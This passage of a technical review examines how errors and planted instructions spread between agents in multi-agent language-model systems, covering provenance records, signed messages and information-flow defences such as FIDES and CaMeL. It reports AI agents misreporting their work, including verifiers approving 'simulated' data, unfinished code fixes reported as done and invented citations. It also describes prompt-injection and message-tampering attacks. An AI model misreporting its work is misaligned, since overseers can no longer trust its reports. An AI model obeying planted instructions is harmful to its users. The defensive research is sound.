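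The argument is short. Suppose a receiver has evidence *e* and chooses the answering rule that gives it the best expected result. If it also gets a message *m*, it can choose among all rules that use both *e* and *m*. Those include every rule that uses *e* and ignores *m*, so its best option can't have become worse:

best expected result with *e* and *m* ≥ best expected result with *e* alone.

The 297 lost answers don't contradict this by themselves, because the guarantee is only about averages. Even an ideal receiver would sometimes make an error by trusting a usually reliable sender, and it would accept those losses because the sender's correct messages brought larger gains.

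The stronger evidence is that messages lowered average accuracy in many settings. In the 20 settings that don't involve DROP, Gong and colleagues found a statistically significant loss in 13, or in six after correcting for the 20 tests. Messages significantly raised accuracy in four. Averaged over all the settings, messages lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

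In 11 of the 13 losses, the receiver was Kimi, GLM-5 or Qwen3.6-Plus, all of which did better alone than the sender, GPT-4o mini. When Gong and colleagues used stronger senders, the message never reduced average accuracy. This suggests that receivers give too much weight to weaker senders. The theoretical guarantee assumes that the receiver knows how reliable the sender is, but these prompts did not include the sender's accuracy. The receivers may therefore have been able to ignore the message but misjudged when to do so.

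A message can also do harm without being wrong. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*, define a message's value as the gain available to the best possible reader minus a "protocol tax", the extra mistakes that the actual reader makes because of the message. The gain can't be negative, because the best reader could ignore the message, but the tax can be larger than the gain. In their tests, summaries from a large Qwen model raised a smaller one's accuracy from 63.3% to 77.5% on a code benchmark. On ToolSandbox, which tests the use of software tools, the large model's summaries lowered the small model's accuracy from 88.9% to 65.3%. Summaries from a copy of the small model raised it to 91.7%, so a more capable sender isn't always easier to understand.

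### When a check pays for itself

If receivers can't reliably ignore wrong messages, a gate could remove them first, though it will also remove some correct ones. Whether the gate is worth having depends on six quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the message is wrong
- *d*, the share of wrong messages that the gate detects
- *L*, the loss averted by rejecting a wrong message
- *f*, the share of correct messages that the gate wrongly rejects
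- *H*, the harm of rejecting a correct message
- *c*, the cost of running the check

A message is wrong and detected with probability *p·d*, which saves *L*. It is correct but rejected with probability (1 − *p*)·*f*, which costs *H*. The check is therefore worthwhile when

*p·d·L* > *c* + (1 − *p*)·*f·H*.

If the check itself costs almost nothing, the condition depends only on the gate's precision, the share of rejected messages that really are wrong. Precision equals *p·d* / (*p·d* + (1 − *p*)·*f*). Setting *c* to zero and rearranging gives

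precision > *H* / (*L* + *H*).

The gate needs to be right more than half the time if rejecting a correct message does as much harm as rejecting a wrong one does good, and more than nine times in ten if the harm is nine times the good.

Gong and colleagues' results make it possible to calculate *L* and *H*. On BIRD, removing the wrong messages raised accuracy on those questions by 10.9 percentage points, so *L* is 10.9. They don't list *H* directly, but removing every message, right or wrong, lowered accuracy by 1.3 points overall. Since 61.3% of the messages were wrong, removing those contributed a gain of about 6.7 points to the total. Removing the correct ones must then have cost about 8.0 points, which comes to 20.7 points on the 38.7% of questions where the sender was right. The break-even precision is

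20.7 / (10.9 + 20.7) = 66%.

On 2WikiMultihopQA the same calculation gives 25.4 / (1.7 + 25.4), or 94%. Both figures match those Gong and colleagues report. For LBMusique, which they leave out, the result is 74%.

The experiments also used a real detector, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read each message together with the receiver's evidence and flagged likely errors. The table tests the rule by comparing the change in accuracy it predicts from the average *L* and *H* with the change measured when the receiver answered flagged questions without the message.

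| | BIRD | LBMusique | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of messages that were wrong | 61.3% | 43.8% | 13.3% |
| *L*, gain from removing a wrong message | 10.9 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| *H*, loss from removing a correct message | 20.7 | 18.9 | 25.4 |
| Precision needed to break even | 66% | 74% | 94% |
| Detector's actual precision | 91.8% | 81.1% | 35.0% |
| Predicted change in accuracy | +3.4 | +0.4 | −2.7 |
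| Measured change in accuracy | +6.0 | +1.4 | −1.2 |

The rule correctly predicts the direction of all three changes, but their measured sizes are uncertain because each benchmark has at most 160 questions. All three results were somewhat better than predicted, possibly because the correct messages that the detector wrongly flagged were less helpful than most.

The detector's precision fell from 92% to 35% mainly because 2WikiMultihopQA had fewer errors to find. It wrongly flagged similar shares of correct messages on the two datasets, 9% on BIRD and 12.5% on 2WikiMultihopQA. But only 16 of the 120 messages on 2WikiMultihopQA were wrong, so the false alarms outnumbered the errors it caught. If 61.3% of those messages had been wrong, the same detection and false-alarm rates would have given a precision of about 85%. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that check citations, describes the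 same problem and recommends using language models for checking mainly where errors are common or where a person reviews the flagged items.

To be worth using on 2WikiMultihopQA, a gate that caught as many errors as this one could reject no more than about one correct message in 220. Ordinary code can sometimes be that precise, as in *The Hallucination Snowball*, where the gates matched numbers against a list of correct values.

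### What to do with a rejected message

*L* and *H* also depend on what happens after the gate rejects a message. Gong and colleagues tried passing the question, without the message, to a different model. This raised accuracy by 21.7–30.8 points on the questions the sender got wrong. Their results imply that the break-even precision then falls to about 37% on BIRD, 18% on LBMusique and 33% on 2WikiMultihopQA. With this fallback, even the imprecise detector raised accuracy on 2WikiMultihopQA, from 74.2% to 76.9%.

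Some of the replacements were better models, and it's unclear why a pipeline wouldn't use those from the start. But capability doesn't fully explain the gains. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini are about equally accurate alone on BIRD (44.0% and 43.3%). On the questions that the sender had got wrong, GPT-4.1 mini recovered 17.4 points as a replacement, compared with 10.9 for GPT-4o mini without the message.

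Deleting a message can be a mistake even when the gate correctly identifies its answer as wrong. When Kimi was the sender on LBMusique, its wrong messages raised the receiver's accuracy by 10.5 points on average. They did harm on the 18 questions that the receiver could solve alone but helped on the other 69, often because the right answer appeared in Kimi's reasoning before its wrong conclusion. *L* is negative here, so even a perfectly precise detector wouldn't justify removing the messages. Correcting the message may work better. Telling the receiver which claim conflicted with which evidence helped more than a general warning about possible errors, while pointing to an invented conflict didn't help.

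### Estimating the chance that a message is wrong

The rule can also be solved for *p*. A check is worthwhile when

*p* > (*c* + *f·H*) / (*d·L* + *f·H*).

If checking uses no resources, the detector's measured rates give a threshold of about 21% on BIRD and 81% on 2WikiMultihopQA. The simplest estimate of *p* is the sender's error rate on past tasks with known answers, but an average doesn't identify which individual messages to check.

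Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, estimate the risk of error for each agent from the record of a completed run. Their method, Interaction-Effect Propagation (IE-Prop), begins with a score *b* based on the agent's own uncertainty, such as its stated confidence. It then adjusts the score for the exchange with the sender. In a simple chain, the receiver's risk is

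*r* = σ(*b* + (1 − *r*ₛ)·δ₀ + *r*ₛ·δ₁),

where *r*ₛ is the sender's estimated risk and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. A small neural network calculates δ₀ and δ₁ from the question, the agents' roles and what both agents wrote. δ₀ is the adjustment if the sender was right, and δ₁ the adjustment if it was wrong. If the receiver seems to have copied the sender, δ₁ should be positive, because a wrong sender then makes a wrong receiver more likely. If the receiver seems to have corrected the sender, δ₁ can be negative. The calculation starts with the first agent and continues along the chain, so a doubtful early step raises or lowers the estimates for later ones.

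Ganguly and colleagues trained IE-Prop on runs of four small Qwen3 agents where the right answers were known. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that it assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. In the chains, IE-Prop averaged 0.655, compared with 0.631 without the risk carried over from earlier steps. It scored lower, 0.56–0.61, on types of question it wasn't trained on.

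These scores are too low to base many decisions on IE-Prop alone. It also needs the receiver's output, so it can flag a step to be rerun but can't stop a message before the receiver reads it. The rule needs an actual probability, but the scores IE-Prop assigns rank risks and may not be calibrated, so a developer would first have to compare them with known error rates.

A ranking is still useful when there is only enough money for a few checks, if it accounts for the value of each check. Krishnamaneni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculated error rates for nine voting agents that sometimes all rely on the same bad evidence. When 90% of agents erred during a shared failure, checking the closest votes did worse than checking at random, because the wrong votes were nearly unanimous. The final error rate was 10.0% with checks on the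 closest votes, 9.4% with random checks and 6.7% with checks chosen to reduce expected error the most.

The receiver could also act as its own gate, deciding after it reads the message whether to keep its new answer. *One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) explains why this is difficult. Giving up an answer does harm only if the answer was right, so to identify harmful changes, the receiver must already be able to identify which of its original answers were right. Across six families of models, the best available signals for this reached an AUROC of only 0.64–0.89. A gate based on the model's confidence could block about 95% of harmful changes only by also blocking most of the helpful ones. Hu therefore recommends giving the receiver new information before it revises, such as retrieved evidence or an outside check.

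### Longer tasks, weaker evidence and longer chains

Gong and colleagues tested only questions with short answers that a program can mark right or wrong, not reports or plans, where an agent might adopt part of a message and reject the rest. But something similar happens in longer work. In 19 of the failed runs that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examines, an agent explicitly acknowledged evidence against the error and carried on unchanged. One verifier noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" and still reported those gyms as verified.

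The receivers also had ideal evidence, such as exactly the right passages or the full description of a database. Real searches miss things, and a receiver with poorer evidence would have fewer right answers to lose and more to gain from another agent's message, so *H* would probably be higher and a gate would need to be more precise. When receivers had no evidence, messages raised accuracy in every setting, by 11 to 76 points.

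Testing whether a substituted answer survives to the end of a chain requires more than one handoff. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (Hsu, Ku and Chen, 2026) studied chains of three agents that judged whether Taiwanese officials should be recalled from office. Every agent had the same official evidence, but the first also read ten slanted social media comments, which moved its judgement by 0.171 on a scale from −1 to +1. The shift shrank to 0.105 by the second agent and 0.078 by the third, a drop of 54%, as each agent partly returned to its own reading of the evidence.

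The remaining shift was smaller when the agents sent only their verdict and confidence, without their reasons. The later agents' average drift from the judgements they would have made alone fell from 0.097 to 0.021. Leaving out the reasons would also have removed the useful steps in Kimi's wrong messages, and Hsu and colleagues did not measure how this affects accuracy when the sender is right.

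## Claims that travel with their evidence

Hsu and colleagues reduced the influence of a slanted message by sending less of it. Another approach is to attach to each claim a record of where it came from.

### A record for each claim

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested this on chains of five agents. Their record holds the claim, its support status, its source, the evidence for it and its transmission history, which lists the agents that have handled the claim and counts the handoffs. No new evidence enters the chain, so each agent has to return the status, source and evidence unchanged and update only the history:

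(claim, status, source, evidence, history, *n*) → (claim, status, source, evidence, history + this agent, *n* + 1)

The agent may reword the claim, but the meaning should stay the same.

Recording a claim's source and certainty in separate fields protects information that is easily lost from ordinary sentences. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) describes a memory store for agents that turned all 12 attributed claims and 11 of 12 rumours into plain, unattributed facts. For example, it changed "Rumor has it X was promoted" to "X was promoted to admin". Anyone who later wants to know a claim's origin has to reconstruct it from the system's logs.

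Cao and Dou took claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and chose only those that the evidence from Wikipedia was insufficient to support or refute. They passed the claims along chains of five agents, using five small open models (Gemma 3 4B, Granite 3.3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B). Some chains used the same model for every agent, while a mixed chain used all five models in a fixed order. In the baseline, each agent received only the previous agent's text. Every agent had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next one, although none could verify anything. A program that judges whether one sentence implies another then compared the fifth agent's output with the original claim.

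| After the fifth agent | One model, text only | One model, with record | Mixed chain, text only | Mixed chain, with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning as the original | 62.7% | 97.0% | 31.3% | 95.7% |
| Original claim plus additions | 14.7% | 0.5% | 28.9% | 0.7% |
| Only part of the original | 3.9% | 0.0% | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Contradicts the original | 11.4% | 1.6% | 20.7% | 2.1% |
| Original claim lost | 7.4% | 1.0% | 12.3% | 1.4% |
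| Share of details that are unsupported additions | 31.1% | 2.1% | 59.0% | 2.9% |

The improvements are very large, but a program that copied the claim word for word would have scored perfectly. The record may have worked partly by encouraging agents to copy, since it puts the claim in its own field. Cao and Dou didn't test the fields separately or try a structured message without provenance, so their results can't show how much the status, source or history contributed.

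One model, Mistral, also accounts for much of the decline in the mixed chain. The share of outputs with the original meaning fell from 79.3% to 41.6% when Mistral rewrote them. Mistral also returned a complete record only 64.6% of the time, compared with more than 99% for each of the other four models. Cao and Dou never varied the order of the models, so Mistral's position in the chain may have contributed to these results.

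A claim that reaches the end of the chain unchanged is still unsupported. The framework doesn't verify or block claims, so it is useful only if the last agent pays attention to their status. In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) found that a label can make a large difference. They invented 100 claims about fictional subjects and wrote five web pages for each, all relying on one weak source, such as a forum post by someone who admitted to guessing. When they asked GPT-4o about the sources, it judged 97 of the 100 cases correctly. But when the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of the 100 answers called the claim established. Attaching GPT-4o's own label to the summary reduced this to 3.

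With correct labels, four OpenAI models presented none of 400 weak claims as established and accepted all 384 well-supported ones, so the label didn't simply make them more cautious. Raw information about sources helped much less. GPT-4o mini still presented 22 of 30 weak claims as established when given the citation links between pages, but none when given the conclusion to draw from them. For weaker models, the status field probably matters more than the list of sources.

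### What counts as support

The rule that a claim's status stays the same when an agent merely passes it on follows from a more general principle. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, a theoretical paper, call the support for a claim *P* its warrant and define it as

warrant(*P*) = ⟨*O*, *I*⟩,

where *O* is the set of observations behind the claim and *I* is the set of inference rules that lead from them to *P*. A step adds warrant only if it brings in a new observation or a new validated rule, such as a mathematical derivation or a verified algorithm. Laundering is then a gain in status at a boundary, such as a tool call or a handoff, without any such step. A laundered claim can still be true.

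In an example from Romanchuk and Bondar, a developer wraps a language model in a tool called "risk expert". An agent calls the tool, the model outputs "High risk", and the software stores this as a tool result, just as it would store a reading from a database. To prevent this, they would label each tool as an observer, a computation or a generator. Observers, such as sensors and database queries, report the state of the world. Computations transform existing observations by fixed rules. Generators, such as language models, produce new statements, which the system must not treat as observations.

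A search tool shows only what a page says, so finding the brochure is an observation of the manufacturer's claim, not of the bus's range. The number of observations can be misleading because the definition, read literally, counts each of the five pages in LaunderBench as a new observation, although together they add nothing to the original guess. Seven of the twelve models that Jiao and colleagues tested presented 29–96% of such claims as established. A record therefore has to trace sources back far enough to show whether they are independent.

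### Whether a reviewer's approval adds support

Romanchuk and Bondar apply the same test to reviewers. One agent claims that a task should have priority, and a validator agent replies that the analysis is correct. The system adds this reply to the claim's evidence and marks the claim "validated". They regard this as laundering because the validator supplied no observation and applied no validated rule. The reviewer of the Boeing report also did neither.

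A reviewer can add support for a claim by doing more than reading it. If it opens the filing and finds the figure, the passage is a new observation. If it repeats a calculation in code, the arithmetic is a validated rule. The record should include the passage or the calculation so that the next agent can check it. A bare report of success can be wrong. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) found that four of ten code fixes that a working system of agents had reported as done failed a mechanical check for the named code and the place that calls it.

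Romanchuk and Bondar also argue that even an ideal model's verdict adds nothing, because it is only another statement. This seems too strict. If somebody has measured how often a reviewer is right, its verdict is evidence in the same way as a reading from a tested thermometer. Suppose one figure in five is wrong. The reviewer flags 72% of the wrong figures, as GPT-4o did at the first stage of Singh and Pawar's pipeline, and 10% of the right ones. The chance that an approved figure is wrong is then

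(0.2 × 0.28) / (0.2 × 0.28 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 7%,

down from 20%. The 10% is an assumption, though, and approval from a reviewer that flagged 72% of the right figures too would mean nothing. A second approval from the same model would also add little, because it would probably miss the same errors. A careful record would list approvals separately from the evidence and state what each reviewer could see and how often it is known to err.

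### One claim through three handoffs

Cao and Dou's rule covers agents that pass a claim on, but an analyst makes new claims out of old ones. Under the definition of warrant, the record of a calculated claim should name its inputs and method, and the claim's status should be no better than that of its weakest input.

Suppose a researcher agent is studying a ferry company. The company's annual report gives 2025 revenue of €412 million, which the researcher records as claim A, with the page number and a quotation. The researcher can't open the previous year's report, so it takes the 2024 figure from a news article (claim B). An analyst agent calculates a growth rate from the two figures (claim C), and a writer agent turns it into a sentence (claim D).

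| | Researcher to analyst | Analyst to writer | Writer to reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | B: Revenue in 2024 was €380 million | C: Revenue grew 8.4% in 2025 | D: "Revenue grew 8.4% in 2025, driven by new routes" |
| Status | Second-hand, accounts not seen | Second-hand, because B is | Growth second-hand, cause unsupported |
| Source | News article | Claims A and B | Claim C |
| Evidence | "Sales came to €380 million" | (412 − 380) / 380 = 0.084, run as code | C for the growth, none for the cause |
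| History | Researcher | Researcher, analyst | Researcher, analyst, writer |
| Handoffs | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A reviewer given only the final sentence could accept it, reject it or repeat the research. With the record, it can quickly redo the division and see that B is the figure to check. It can probably check B on the page the researcher already found, because companies usually print the previous year's revenue next to the current year's. If that page gives €395 million for 2024, growth was only 4.3%, and an error of about 4% in B had nearly doubled the reported growth.

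The reviewer can also delete "driven by new routes" or ask the writer for evidence. If the company later corrects its 2024 revenue, a program can find every claim that depends on that figure. Under the rule for when a check is worthwhile, the record makes checking easier, which lowers *c*, and allows a separate estimate of *p* for each claim. Developers can also enforce the status in code, for example by preventing an unsupported claim from triggering a payment.

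*Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes similar records for research agents. Its example is an agent that reports an accuracy gain of 4.2 points when the experiment log shows a smaller gain or none. A reviewer can search for claims marked unsupported or contradicted and follow their links to the log, without reading every step the agent took.

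*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that receivers benefit from seeing the evidence itself. The paper studies AI-Q, a working Nvidia system in which several agents write a research report with citations. The researcher agent's notes had faithfulness or citation mistakes in 71% of sampled sentences, while only 4% of the passages copied from single documents had problems. When the lead agent received those passages instead of the notes, the share of claims that their cited sources supported rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. That gain is not much larger than the standard errors of about four points each. Citation precision, the share of citations that help to support their claims, rose more clearly, from 87.6% to 94.1%.

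### When the record itself is wrong

An agent can invent a figure's source as well as the figure itself. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) describes a literature review in which 7 of the 21 papers an agent cited had never appeared in its search results. Early versions of the same system also published invented tables and cited real datasets as their source.

How far to trust a field depends on who or what filled it in. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish links the software running the agent logs directly, links a person or model infers afterwards, and links the agent declares itself. They consider declared links the weakest. Code should therefore fill in as many fields as it can. It can log which pages an agent opened, count the handoffs and copy the source from one record to the next. Mistral could not have lost the source if code had copied it.

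Code can also check quotations. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one agent lists the requirements in a user's request and supports each with a quotation. A program discards any requirement whose quotation doesn't appear word for word in the request. *ASTRA* (2026), a system that diagnoses technical faults, keeps claims that fail its evidence check but marks them "[UNVERIFIED]" so the agent writing the report can treat them cautiously.

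A citation can point to a real source that doesn't support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) checked citations in reports by 14 models. For the leading commercial models, more than 94% of the links worked, but a model judge found that the cited page supported only 39–77% of the claims. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, allowing longer searches, that share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The judge also failed claims when the page was silent or unclear, so many of the failed claims may be true, and newer models may do better. Copying a record faithfully doesn't fix a bad citation. Hirsch and colleagues found statistics that agents had passed on word for word, together with a citation that had never supported them.

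Someone therefore has to compare the claim with its evidence, and that check is also imperfect. *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (2026) tested an agent that did this for 2,335 claims. It sent back 88.5% of the problem claims for review, but also 32.8% of the supported ones. Because 61% of all the claims had problems, about 81% of those it sent back were problem claims. At the same rates, that share would fall to 23% if only one claim in ten had a problem.

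A claim is easier to compare with its evidence when it is a single value with a precise location in the source. *EviSearch* (2026), which extracts data from clinical trial reports, attaches a page and a quotation to every value it accepts. An independent reading of the source gave the same value in 98.9% of cases. EviSearch's overall accuracy was lower, at 91.7%, presumably because it missed some values or chose the wrong one from the right page.

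Records also make messages longer, because every calculated claim points to inputs that have their own sources. Chen and colleagues' signed lists of requirements used on average 1.25 times as many tokens as an ordinary structured handoff, including runs that stopped early because the system detected tampering. Without an attack, they used 1.51 times as many.

The sender can store much of the evidence once, outside the message, and pass on the claim, its status and a link. In Jiao and colleagues' experiments, the receiving model needed only a short briefing and a correct label, not the source pages. But the receiver can detect a wrong label only by opening the evidence, so it should have access to that evidence when a lot depends on the claim.

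### What a signature proves

To sign a message digitally, the sender's software uses a secret key to calculate a signature from the message's exact contents. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. A valid signature proves that the holder of the key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't prove that the message is true. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), a specification for signed digital documents, states that "Verifiability of a credential does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein."

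Chen and colleagues' experiment shows both the benefit and the limit of signing. One agent listed the user's requirements, then the system passed the list to other agents and used a program to check their final decision against it. In one attack, a relay rewrote a requirement on the way. With unsigned lists, the small model Qwen3-8B then made decisions that broke the user's requirements in 79.2% of runs. With signed lists, it never did, because the system detected the change and refused to act. Signing prevented these bad decisions without producing good ones. When nobody tampered with the lists, the system let through the same share of bad decisions, 14.6%, with signed and unsigned lists.

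Another attack placed one misleading line where the first agent would read it before the software signed the list. Bad decisions with signed lists rose from 14.6% to 37.5% for Qwen3-8B and from 16.7% to 97.2% for gemma-4-12b. All of these bad decisions followed from a list that was already wrong when the software signed it. Signing doesn't catch honest mistakes either. If the ferry researcher had misread €412 million as €421 million, a signature would have protected the wrong figure.

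Signatures are most useful when messages pass through software that the receiver doesn't control. Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets developers sign the card that describes an agent, but Chen and colleagues note that it defines no such protection for messages. Ordinary code also has to check the signature before the model reads the message. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) points out that a model can reason only about defects that are visible in the text it reads.

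*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) addresses unreliable senders, which can sign false claims with their own keys. In its protocol, a separate service keeps a log of the agent's actions that the agent cannot edit. A message carries the relevant log entries, and the receiver marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed. A claim that rests only on the agent's own report never counts as proven. In a test with 712 false claims, the receiver accepted 10 and marked 76 as unproven, while a receiver of plain Agent2Agent messages would have accepted all 712. All 10 accepted claims were out of date, such as a report that tests had passed when they had failed again after a later code change.

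A message with one claim is about 4–6 kilobytes and takes about a millisecond to check. But the receiver has to trust the logging service, and the protocol covers only four kinds of event: tests passing, a person approving something, the agent reaching a website, and the agent writing a file. It could prove that the ferry researcher had connected to the newspaper's website, but not that the company's revenue was €380 million.

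## Trust labels that restrict what an agent may do

A record of where a claim came from helps only if the receiving agent takes it into account. Information-flow control doesn't rely on the agent to do this, because ordinary code outside the model labels each piece of data, works out the labels of everything derived from it, and blocks actions that the labels rule out.

Developers built these systems mainly to defend against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page or email, hoping an agent will obey them. The rules treat a false figure on a web page the same way as a planted instruction, so they may also help against ordinary errors.

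### Two rules from the 1970s

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, trace the approach to two works on computer security. In 1976, Dorothy Denning proposed giving every value a security class and letting information move only where the order of the classes permits. The classes form a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes have a least upper bound, called their join. The simplest lattice for integrity has two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). Data made from several sources takes the join of their labels:

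T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U.

One untrusted source therefore makes the whole result untrusted. The other rule, from a 1977 report by K. J. Biba, forbids low-integrity data from influencing actions that require higher integrity.

Suppose an investment fund asks an agent to write a report on a ferry company and enter the company's revenue growth in the fund's valuation model. The model accepts only trusted input because the fund trades automatically based on it. The agent reads two annual reports from the regulator's database, which the fund trusts, and a news article about new routes, which the fund doesn't trust.

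| Step | Label of the data | Label of the agent's context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Read the fund's request | Trusted | Trusted |
| Read the 2024 annual report (revenue €380 million) | Trusted | Trusted |
| Read the 2025 annual report (revenue €412 million) | Trusted | Trusted |
| Read the news article | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| Write the report | Untrusted | Untrusted |

The report is untrusted because joining two trusted labels with an untrusted one gives an untrusted label (T ⊔ T ⊔ U = U). When the agent then tries to enter growth of 8.4% in the valuation model, the system blocks it. The figure is correct and depends only on the annual reports, but the language model had all three documents in its context when it produced the figure. The code outside the language model can't determine which documents influenced the figure, so it labels everything the language model writes after reading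 the article as untrusted.

### How FIDES hides what the planner need not read

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, designed a system called FIDES to avoid this problem. Its planner is the language model that decides which tool to call next. FIDES keeps a running label for the planner's context, which starts as trusted because it holds only the user's request and the developer's instructions. Each round then has four steps:

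1. A tool returns data with labels attached. Parts of the same result can have different labels, such as a trusted timestamp and an untrusted email body.
2. If adding some of the data would make the context less trusted, FIDES stores that data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
3. The planner chooses its next call. It can pass a variable to a tool by name without reading the contents.
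4. FIDES fills in the contents and compares the labels of the call and its arguments with the tool's policy. If they break the policy, FIDES blocks the call and tells the planner, which can try something else.

The policy can treat each argument differently. A messaging tool might require a trusted recipient but accept untrusted text.

With FIDES, the fund's planner would read the annual reports and leave the article in a variable. It could have a second, isolated model write the report from all three documents. The isolated model has no tools, so a planted instruction couldn't make it act. The report would come back in another variable, labelled untrusted, and the planner could save it without reading it. The planner's context would stay trusted, so the valuation model would accept the 8.4%.

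Sometimes the planner needs to know what a variable contains before it can choose its next step. It can open the variable, but its context then becomes untrusted, which restricts everything it does afterwards. Or it can ask the isolated model a question with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no. FIDES records this limit in the label, and a developer may let an untrusted yes or no influence an action because a single bit has almost no room for a planted instruction.

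A single-bit answer can still be factually wrong. If the article reports a ferry route that doesn't exist, the isolated model will answer yes when the planner asks whether the company is adding routes.

Microsoft (2026), where Costa and colleagues work, has since added FIDES to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). As Girrens and Wang describe it, a "privileged" model turns the user's request into a program before any outside data arrives. A "quarantined" model interprets documents while the program runs, but it can't change the program. The privileged model never sees what the documents contain, so nothing in them can change what it does.

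A program fixed in advance to pay an invoice can follow exactly the steps the user wanted and still send the money to an account number from a forged invoice. CaMeL therefore attaches to each value a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and checks these records against a policy for each tool. These policies can express more than a simple comparison of labels, but Girrens and Wang point out that the protection then depends on someone writing every policy correctly.

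In the ferry example, the record for the growth rate would list only the annual reports. The valuation model could accept the rate even though the same program had also read the article.

CaMeL is less flexible than FIDES. If a user asks an agent to do the jobs listed in an email, CaMeL's privileged model can't write the program without reading the email. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, contrast this with FIDES, whose planner may open the email and accept the restrictions that follow.

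### What the labels stop and what they cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks and a set of planted instructions. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, the attacks succeeded 152 times against a basic planner and 21 times against FIDES. With policy checks, no attack succeeded against either.

The table gives the percentage of tasks each planner completed when there was no attack. The averages give the four groups of tasks equal weight.

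| | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic planner, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Basic planner, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

The checks halved the basic planner's completion rate but lowered FIDES's by only about 11 points. FIDES had already lost about 24 points before any checks, partly because GPT-4o often mixed up variables or failed to use the isolated model when it should have. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 handled the variables and the isolated model better, which reduced that loss to 6.3 points. The policy causes other failures by design. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is supposed to prevent.

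With newer models, agents still complete far fewer tasks when policies restrict them. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, ran CaMeL with four models from Anthropic and OpenAI on AgentDojo's 21 messaging tasks. Depending on the model, CaMeL completed 13–17 tasks without policies and 4–6 with them. Their own system, ELBA, completed 14–18 without policies and 8–10 with them. ELBA uses a different style of policy, so some of its advantage may come from the rules it enforces.

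All four models resisted every standard AgentDojo attack on these tasks, even without policies. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated a worst case by forcing ELBA's subagents to obey any planted instruction they read. Between 16% and 42% of the attacks then succeeded without policies, and none succeeded with them.

Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, has the planner write a complete plan in a small special-purpose language, then checks the labels of every step before any tool runs. In a test of 949 attacks with a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, the label checks reduced the number of successful attacks from four to zero. But the share of runs in which the agent completed the user's task fell from 54.7% to 29.5%. That is about 240 fewer completed tasks, or 60 for each attack stopped.

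Under the rule for when a check is worthwhile, SPA's labels would be worth using only if a successful attack did more than 60 times the harm of a lost task. That could easily be true of bank transfers but probably not of drafting reports. The threshold also depends on the attacker. The attacks tested were standard ones, and SPA's fixed plans had already stopped nearly all of them, so the labels could be more useful against a more determined attacker.

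Kolluri and colleagues argue that labels reduce performance less than such comparisons suggest. The comparisons match a protected agent working alone with an unprotected one that would, in practice, need a person to approve each consequential action. When the researchers counted only tasks completed without any approval, the protected agents came out ahead instead. With OpenAI's o3-mini, a basic agent completed 24.3%, FIDES 50.1% and the researchers' own system, Prudentia, 59.1%.

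Prudentia builds on FIDES by showing the planner the labels and policies, so it can avoid steps that would be blocked. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which changes its label to trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse it once instead of giving ten separate approvals.

But endorsement raises the trust label on the whole email without adding any evidence, so it is only as reliable as the person's reading of the email. Kolluri and colleagues warn that people who are often asked for approval start to give it without much thought.

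### A trusted agent's mistake keeps its trusted label

Suppose the fund's planner doesn't read the news article but misreads the 2024 revenue as €308 million instead of €380 million, and so calculates growth of 34%. Its context contains only trusted data, so the valuation model accepts the figure. The same rule blocked the correct figure of 8.4% when the planner had read an irrelevant article.

The labels worked as designed in both cases. They restrict which sources can influence an action but don't establish that a value is true. In FIDES, whatever the planner writes takes the label of what it has read, so a mistake it makes after reading trusted documents is labeled as trusted.

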